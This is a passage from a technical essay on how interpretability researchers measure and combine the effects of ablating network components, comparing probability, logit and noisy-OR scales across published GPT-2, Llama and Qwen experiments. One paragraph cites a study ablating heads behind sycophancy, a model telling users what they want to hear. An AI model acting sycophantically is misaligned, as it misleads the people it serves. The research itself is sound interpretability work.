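Pooling can also make noisy-OR appear to fail when it holds on every prompt. Suppose the starting probability is always 0.10, and A and B each have a power of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest. Either component alone raises the average probability to 0.55, as in the running example. If both are strong on the same prompts, the average with both is 0.63. If each is strong on the prompts where the other is weak, the average is 0.92. Noisy-OR applied to the averages predicts 0.775, which is wrong in both cases.

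With log-odds, the effect computed from average probabilities can differ from every weighted average of the effects on individual prompts. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a component raises the log-odds of one of them by 2 on each of two prompts, from −2 to 0 on the first and from 2 to 4 on the second. The average probability of that answer rises from 0.50 to 0.74, which is a gain of only 1.05 in log-odds. No weighting of the two effects can produce 1.05, since both are 2.

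Statisticians call a measure collapsible if the effect in a whole population is always a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. Colnet and colleagues prove that ΔP, the risk ratio and the survival ratio are collapsible (the weights may depend on outcomes without the treatment) and that the odds ratio is not. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a drug has an odds ratio of about 0.17 among women and about 0.17 among men, but 0.26 in the whole population, even though there is no confounding.

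Logit differences can be averaged over prompts, as Wang and colleagues and many others do, because the average change in logit difference always equals the change in the average. If someone instead pools probabilities or counts right answers, and then converts the total into log-odds, the change in those log-odds may not equal the average change across prompts. A component's average effect in logits therefore can't be recovered from its effect on accuracy.

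### Predicting effects on other prompts

Researchers usually want to know how strong a component's effect is on prompts beyond the ones they tested. Doctors have the same problem when their patients differ from the people in a trial, and Colnet and colleagues ask which measures of an effect are easiest to generalize from one group to the other.

They favour ΔP when the size of the effect is unrelated to the starting risk. Predicting ΔP in a new population then requires data only on the characteristics that change the size of the effect and differ in frequency between the two populations. The other measures generally also require data on every characteristic that affects the outcome and differs in frequency. In one of their simulations, the populations differed in four characteristics that affected the outcome, but only two of these changed the size of the effect. Those two were enough to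 predict ΔP, while the other measures required all four.

In Russian roulette, however, ΔP depends on the starting risk. It is 0.15 for people with a 10% risk of dying from other causes and 0.017 for those with a 90% risk. The survival ratio is 5/6 for everyone, so it is the same in any population. Colnet and colleagues therefore recommend the survival ratio for a treatment that only ever causes the event and the risk ratio for one that only ever prevents it. These two measures correspond to Cheng's two formulas for causal power.

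No measure generalises best for all network components, because which one stays constant across prompts depends on how the component acts. A researcher can plot each prompt's effect against its starting probability, using each measure in turn, to see which measure varies least. If the new prompts are available, the researcher can usually run the network on them, which is better than any of these corrections.

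### Ratios with small denominators

Vig and colleagues used a relative measure in their early application of mediation analysis to language models. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured gender bias by the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she).

In their example, P(he) is 3.1% and P(she) is 22.4%, so the ratio y = P(he)/P(she) is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises y to about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in y, which is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measure the effect through a neuron or head in the same way, after patching only that component.

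They chose a proportional change because y varied so much between sentences. But y is e raised to the logit difference between "he" and "she", so their effect is e^Δ − 1, where Δ is the change in that logit difference. Large changes therefore dominate the average. If Δ is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, the effects are 1.7 and 147, and their average of 75 mostly reflects the second prompt. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. On single prompts, effects of those sizes would correspond to changes of 4.9 and 2.8 logits, a much smaller contrast.

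The measure also affects conclusions about how components combine. When Vig and colleagues changed all the neurons in GPT-2 small at once, the effect was 112.3, but the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another. However, an effect of 112.3 on a single prompt is a change of 4.73 logits. If 1,000 neurons contributed equally to that change and their contributions added up in logits, their separate relative effects would total about 4.74. Additivity in logits would therefore produce roughly the same gap. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other metrics, so the neurons may still reinforce one another, but these two totals are not evidence that they do.

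For attention heads, they found that the joint effect differed from the sum of their individual effects by at most 11.3%. The total effects in those experiments were mostly below 1. Because e^Δ − 1 is close to Δ for small changes, the choice between the relative scale and logits matters much less there.

Small denominators also distort the reported share of a behaviour that a patch or circuit recovers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the usual measure for the Mary and John circuit, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. Suppose the circuit has a logit difference of 3 on one prompt, where the full network has 4, and 1 on another, where the full network has 0.01. The circuit recovers 75% and 10,000%, an average of about 5,000%. Dividing the average logit differences instead gives 99.8%,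 which looks nearly perfect even though the circuit is off by about 1 logit on each prompt.

Researchers limit such extremes in several ways, each of which changes what the score measures. Asiaee sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This removes the 10,000%, but it also gives a patch that hurts the right answer the same score as one that does nothing. Clipping also hides the functional form near the ceiling, because two components that each recover 0.6 can't score above 1 together.

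*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) estimates uncertainty with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on samples repeatedly drawn from the original data. For normalised effects, it keeps only samples in which the denominator has an absolute value of at least 0.01, and it states that the resulting intervals depend on this condition. On one dataset, Vig and colleagues instead dropped every sentence with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This raised the average total effect in GPT-2 small from 0.115 to 0.249, so the filtered average describes only sentences on which the model showed the expected bias fairly strongly.

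### How many prompts an average needs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a component's effect is a random variable because it varies with the prompt and the prompt's corrupted counterpart. When they patched individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, which approximates effects using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

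A component's effect can vary widely between prompts even when its average is known precisely. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. More prompts would reduce that error, but the effect would still differ from prompt to prompt. This variation is a problem for anyone who treats the average as a fixed property of the component.

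Circuits are less stable than average effects because a circuit includes only connections whose scores pass a threshold, and a small change in a score can move a connection across it. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average index across three models and three tasks was 0.561. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8.

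The 0.561 figure may overstate the instability. When Méloux and colleagues used new datasets from the same source instead of resampled ones, the average overlap was 0.790. Resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the two figures should be closer. Part of the difference might come from repeated prompts in the resampled datasets. The index also weights trivial and essential connections equally, so circuits that share the same essential connections can still have a low overlap.

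Average effects can be stable. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its patching experiments with 100 pairs of inputs instead of 50, and the largest effect in each experiment typically changed by only 0.010 in probability. But it kept a pair only if the model answered both inputs correctly, so the results don't cover inputs the model gets wrong.

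Asiaee offers a way to attach valid error margins to such averages. A researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then defines a score between 0 and 1 for each run. For n independent runs fixed in advance, the true mean lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed mean with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.03. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. The simplest version had a margin of about 0.070 after 2,000 runs on the Mary and John task. A version that takes advantage of low variance in the scores had a margin of about 0.005.

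With the narrower intervals, 102 runs were enough to establish that a circuit of 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the logit difference on average, while the simple version needed 1,875. All the circuits Asiaee tested, from 3 to 13 heads, had estimated recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972, so some of the differences between them were too small to establish with 2,000 runs.

Testing many components requires wider margins. If a researcher computes a 95% interval for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, about seven intervals could miss the true value by chance. Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number of components, which makes the margin in the formula above about 1.5 times as wide.

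Asiaee stresses that these methods only estimate the chosen quantity and can't show that it captures the network's causal structure.

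## Testing a functional form by predicting joint ablations

Several functional forms can fit the effects of single interventions equally well but predict different effects for a joint intervention. To test a form, the researcher uses it with the single-intervention effects to predict the joint effect on prompts not used to choose the form, then runs the joint intervention to check. An accurate prediction is evidence for the form on that network and task, but not on others.

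### The procedure

The researcher first fixes everything that could otherwise differ between runs, including the set of components, the value that replaces each one when it is ablated, the output measure and the prompts. It also helps to check the code that performs the ablations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way of zeroing one head acts on the attention layer's output after the heads have been mixed, so it removes part of every head's contribution.

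For each pair of components, the researcher then runs every prompt four times, with neither component, with A alone, with B alone and with both. Each scale g turns the first three results into a prediction of the fourth:

p̂_AB = g⁻¹[ g(p_A) + g(p_B) − g(p_0) ].

The departure from additivity is g(p_AB) − g(p_A) − g(p_B) + g(p_0), which is zero if the form holds. Departures on different scales have different units. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses a version without units, which divides the size of the departure by the summed sizes of the two single effects. Suppose the joint probability in the running example turns out to be 0.80:

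| Effects add in | Predicted joint probability | Departure | Departure without units | Error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| logits | 0.93 | −1.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| −ln(1 − p), noisy-OR | 0.775 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.025 |

Noisy-OR comes closest here, but which form is worst depends on which of the last two columns is used. The unitless version of the error can still make a scale look better than it is if the scale is nearly flat where the joint results fall, so it seems safer to convert every prediction back into a probability before comparing errors. Errors in probability are always small near 0 and 1, so the researcher should also compare errors in logits.

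The researcher makes this comparison on half of the prompts, chooses the form with the smallest error, and uses the other half only to test that choice. If all the prompts come from one sentence template, the test is easier to pass than it looks. Holding out whole templates would make it harder.

To predict the held-out joint results, the researcher can measure the single effects afresh on each new prompt, which tests only the form. The strengths can also come from the first half, but then the prediction also fails if a component's strength changes between prompts. Average strengths can carry over well. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranked all 144 heads by their single effects on two separate sets of prompts, and the rank correlation was 0.974. But a stable ranking of single effects is compatible with any of the forms.

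A form chosen on pairs should predict larger sets without further adjustment. For three components like A, adding probabilities gives 1.45, which is impossible for a probability, while adding logits gives 0.993 and noisy-OR gives 0.8875. Results from small sets may not extend to larger ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and measured the change in KL divergence. Ablating the top six heads together had 17% to 24% of the summed effect of ablating them separately. For the top ten, the joint effect was 96% of the sum for one type of sycophancy and 127% to 148% for the other two.

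We can't tell from these ratios which form is right, because near the clean output the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. If two equal changes add perfectly in logits, together they produce about four times the divergence of one, or twice the sum of their separate effects. The heads could therefore overlap considerably even with a ratio of 96%.

### How many runs the test needs

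Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,441 runs per prompt, including the runs for the intact network and the single ablations. With 1,000 prompts, that is about 10.4 million runs. Testing all triples would add 487,344 runs per prompt.

Testing pairs is feasible in a model this small. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) used 200,000 ablation patterns for each of 1,000 short stories in one experiment on GPT-2, or 200 million evaluations in total. For larger models, researchers need to test fewer combinations. The 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit form only 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, but a researcher who picks heads by their individual effects will leave out dormant backups.

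Researchers can also ablate many components at a time and work out the individual and pair effects from the totals. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) tried this on an artificial system with 64 components and 2,016 possible pairs. Only four of the 2,080 possible individual and pair effects were nonzero. Between 64 and 72 joint measurements were enough to find the interacting pairs and accurately predict the effects of new combinations. So few measurements are enough only when there are few interactions, which a researcher can't assume about a trained network.

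The combinations also need to vary enough to tell the components apart. If every pattern that removes B also removes C, the data fit equally well whether B or C causes the effect. Erramilli deliberately gave an irrelevant component the same on-off pattern as a real cause, and needed patterns that varied the two separately to identify the irrelevant one.

### Fitting strengths to many ablations at once

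Shah and colleagues call their approach component modelling. They ablate random subsets of a network's components, record the output each time, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components are still present:

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components that remain.

The output is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so the regression assumes that effects add approximately in logits. The assumption is only approximate because which wrong answer has the highest logit can change. Shah and colleagues fit a separate set of strengths wᵢ for each image or text and test them on subsets not used in the fit.

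Researchers removed 5% of the components at a time from ResNet-50, an image classifier they divided into 22,720 components. Predictions from a linear regression had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs, while predictions from single ablations reached only 0.34. If effects added in this measure, single ablations would have predicted the joint results perfectly, so the low correlation is direct evidence against additivity in that network, even though the regression did fairly well with the same linear formula.

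In the running example, suppose the joint probability is 0.775, as under noisy-OR, and a researcher fits a linear regression in probability to all four results. The fitted strength of A is 0.3375, the average of its effects with and without B. The model predicts 0.83 for both components together, which is closer to the true value than the 1.00 predicted from single effects. It explains 95% of the variance in the four results, although its form is wrong. Because the strengths are fitted to the joint results, the model's accuracy on them is weaker evidence for its form than accurate predictions from single interventions would be.

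The language models gave mixed results:

| Model and task | 5% of components removed | 2.5% removed | 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, next word in short stories | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

These correlations don't reflect errors of scale, so predictions that were all half as large as the real changes would still have a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.58, even the best rescaling of the linear predictions would explain only about a third of the variance on a typical question. Shah and colleagues admit that a linear model can't be strictly correct for such networks, but defend it on the grounds that it predicts well.

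Erramilli's experiment on the Mary and John task comes closest to the test described above. Erramilli ablated 240 combinations of 13 heads in GPT-2 small: the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative heads, which lower the right name's logit. Erramilli averaged the results over 256 pairs of names and used each fitted model to predict the results for combinations held out from its fit. In the simplest model, each group's effect can depend in any way on how many of its heads are ablated, and the three effects add in logits. The other models also include products of the groups' ablated fractions.

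| Model | Average error in logits | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Group effects add | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Individual head effects add | 0.379 | 0.759 |
| Groups, plus name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Groups, plus name movers × negative heads | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Groups, plus backups × negative heads | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Groups, plus all three products | 0.236 | 0.907 |

A plausible explanation for the most useful product term is that the negative heads suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy. In a related experiment with eight sets of prompts, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were active, but by only 0.44 when the name movers had been removed, because there was less left to suppress.

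Adding a product term for name movers and backups hardly improved the predictions, even though the two groups can interact strongly. On one template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869. Few of the 240 combinations come close to removing both groups completely, so a model can predict most of them well without this interaction. The accuracy of a form therefore depends on which combinations the researcher tests. Four of the eight backups may contribute little to the interaction, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their effects changed by at most 0.02 without the name movers.

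Erramilli held out combinations of heads but not prompts, and compared only models on the logit scale. The unexplained quarter of the variance might reflect real interactions, an unsuitable scale, or both.

Another of Erramilli's experiments also tested on held-out prompts. It pushed the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured the model's tendency to refuse a request. An additive model explained 98.29% of the variance, and adding all 28 pair products raised this only to 98.35%. However, the reported errors imply that the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036 on a readout built from log-probabilities. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of removing whole components.

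*Perturbation Probing* (2026) also kept an additive ranking after measuring interactions directly. It ablated 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B, then compared the summed pair interactions on each prompt with the shortfall left by the single-neuron effects. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so it treated the interactions as noise. With 16 prompts, though, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.33 to 0.63, so the relationship could still be substantial.

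None of these experiments compares scales. A limited search found no published study that compares additive, logit and noisy-OR forms on held-out joint ablations, although one may exist.

Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and the eight backups, both individually and together. The intact logit difference was 2.57. The individual losses added up to 0.67, but the joint loss was 1.30. These published averages allow a rough comparison of functional forms if we treat the two names as the only possible answers and the eleven heads as equally strong. The right name then has a probability of 0.93 before ablation. The predicted probability after joint ablation is 0.88 if effects add in probability, and 0.87 if they add in logits or follow noisy-OR. The measured loss corresponds to 0.78, so all three forms underestimate the damage, and their predictions differ far less from one another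 than from the result. But for a random set of eleven heads, Gong and colleagues found that the effects were roughly additive.

### Scoring heads in each other's presence or absence

Researchers can also assess heads jointly without assuming how their effects combine. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the gates together to maximize the probability of the correct text. It then continues the fitting twice from there, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head is classed as facilitating if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays shut despite the pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both times.

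Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models. The table gives the range across the models.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

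Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had the same role in every run. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either head A or head B is enough for the right answer, a fitting procedure that pushes gates to close can close one of their gates but not both, and the random seed may decide which. Each head would then be facilitating in some runs but not all. Nam and colleagues likewise conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, although some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure.

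Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, instead add heads to a set one at a time. Their models have to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. With L(S) for the loss in log-probability from ablating a set S, the score of a further head h is

L(S with h added) − L(S).

At each step, the procedure adds the head with the highest score. It stops when a new head adds less than 5% of what the first one added, or after ten heads.

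These scores add up to the joint loss of the final set whatever the functional form, but they depend on the order of removal. In the running example with a joint probability of 0.775, removing A first lowers the log-probability by 0.34, and then removing B lowers it by another 1.70. Removing B first would swap the two scores. The scores therefore accurately describe a sequence of ablations but are poor measures of each head's strength.

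In each of five models, the heads chosen this way included only 3 to 5 of the 20 that Kadir and colleagues had chosen by testing heads individually. Ablating either set did about the same damage. This is consistent with redundancy, but the procedures also differed in other ways, since the individual tests included patching and a check that the head mattered more for this task than for others. Kadir and colleagues also ran the search only once per model, and they drew its candidates from the 30 heads with the largest single effects, which excluded any backup head that does nothing until another head is ablated.

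### Learning the scale from the data

Geneticists have a similar problem when they study organisms or proteins with several mutations. Suppose a protein has a folding energy of −3 in suitable units, each of two mutations raises it by 2, and the share of folded protein is 1 / (1 + e^E), where E is the energy. The share is 0.95 without mutations, 0.73 with one and 0.27 with both. One mutation lowers the share by 22 percentage points and both together lower it by 68, so the mutations seem to reinforce each other even though their effects on energy add.

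Global epistasis models allow for this without requiring the geneticist to know the scale beforehand. ("Epistasis" is the geneticists' word for interactions between mutations.) They assume that each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden quantity φ, and that the measured trait is an increasing function of φ:

φ = φ_0 + Σ aᵢxᵢ, trait = h(φ),

where xᵢ is 1 if mutation i is present and 0 otherwise. The strengths aᵢ and the curve h are fitted together, from measurements of many combinations, and the fitted model then has to predict combinations it has not seen. The data determine φ only up to a shift and a stretch, so the geneticist fixes its zero point and its unit by convention.

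The same model could work for ablations, with xᵢ equal to 1 if component i is present. The function h is the inverse of the scale g, so the forms discussed so far are special cases:

| Functional form | h(φ) |
|---|---|
| Effects add in probability | φ |
| Effects add in logits | 1 / (1 + e^−φ) |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − e^−φ |

A researcher could fit a flexible increasing curve and see which of these it resembles, if any. The test needs many pairs of components, because some increasing curve will fit almost any single pair whose effects keep the same sign. With 26 heads, all 325 pairs would have to share one curve. On a single prompt, 26 strengths, a baseline and perhaps five numbers describing the curve would have to account for 352 results. Any reversals of sign would leave errors that no increasing curve could remove.

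A drawback of a flexible functional form is that it can make interactions disappear, as Erramilli's figures for the name movers illustrate. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.463 with the backups running and by 1.519 without them. In the experiment with eight sets of prompts, it lowers the logit difference by 0.304 with the negative heads running and by 2.134 without them. A single rescaling of the logit difference could eliminate both interactions, so that the name movers would have the same effect with or without the backups, and the same effect with or without the negative heads. The rescaling would have to be steep from the clean value down to 0.35 below it, about a quarter as steep further down, and about a seventh as steep above the clean value.

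This scale would predict the joint results without any interactions, but it would describe the network poorly. Other experiments indicate that backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers and that negative heads respond to what the name movers write, and the model includes neither response. Testing on held-out prompts would probably show that this curve is wrong, because its steep part has to sit at the clean logit difference, which varies from prompt to prompt. The same test would not detect a curve that made correct predictions on every prompt for the wrong reason.

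### When the wrong form predicts well

Two forms can also pass the same test because they make nearly the same predictions, as noisy-OR and the logit rule did for the eleven heads. Before running joint ablations, a researcher should therefore compare the forms' predictions and choose prompts on which they differ by more than the expected errors. A form that has passed only where the probabilities are close to 1 remains untested in the middle of the range.

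Whether effects add also depends on what the researcher counts as a component. Erramilli compiled small transformers from programs that detect the letter A followed by the letter B. An additive model predicted the output perfectly when the components included the finished detector. In the same network, when the components included only the information that the previous letter was A and the current one was B, an additive model explained about half of the variance in the detector, and adding the product of the two restored a perfect prediction. An additive result for attention heads therefore doesn't show that the neurons or features inside them combine additively.

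Even a form that predicts every joint ablation correctly may not identify the mechanism. In the running example, a joint probability of 0.775 could come from two independent causes, or from a backup that becomes less active when the other component is present. Distinguishing between them requires another experiment, such as holding the backup heads fixed, as Gong and colleagues did.
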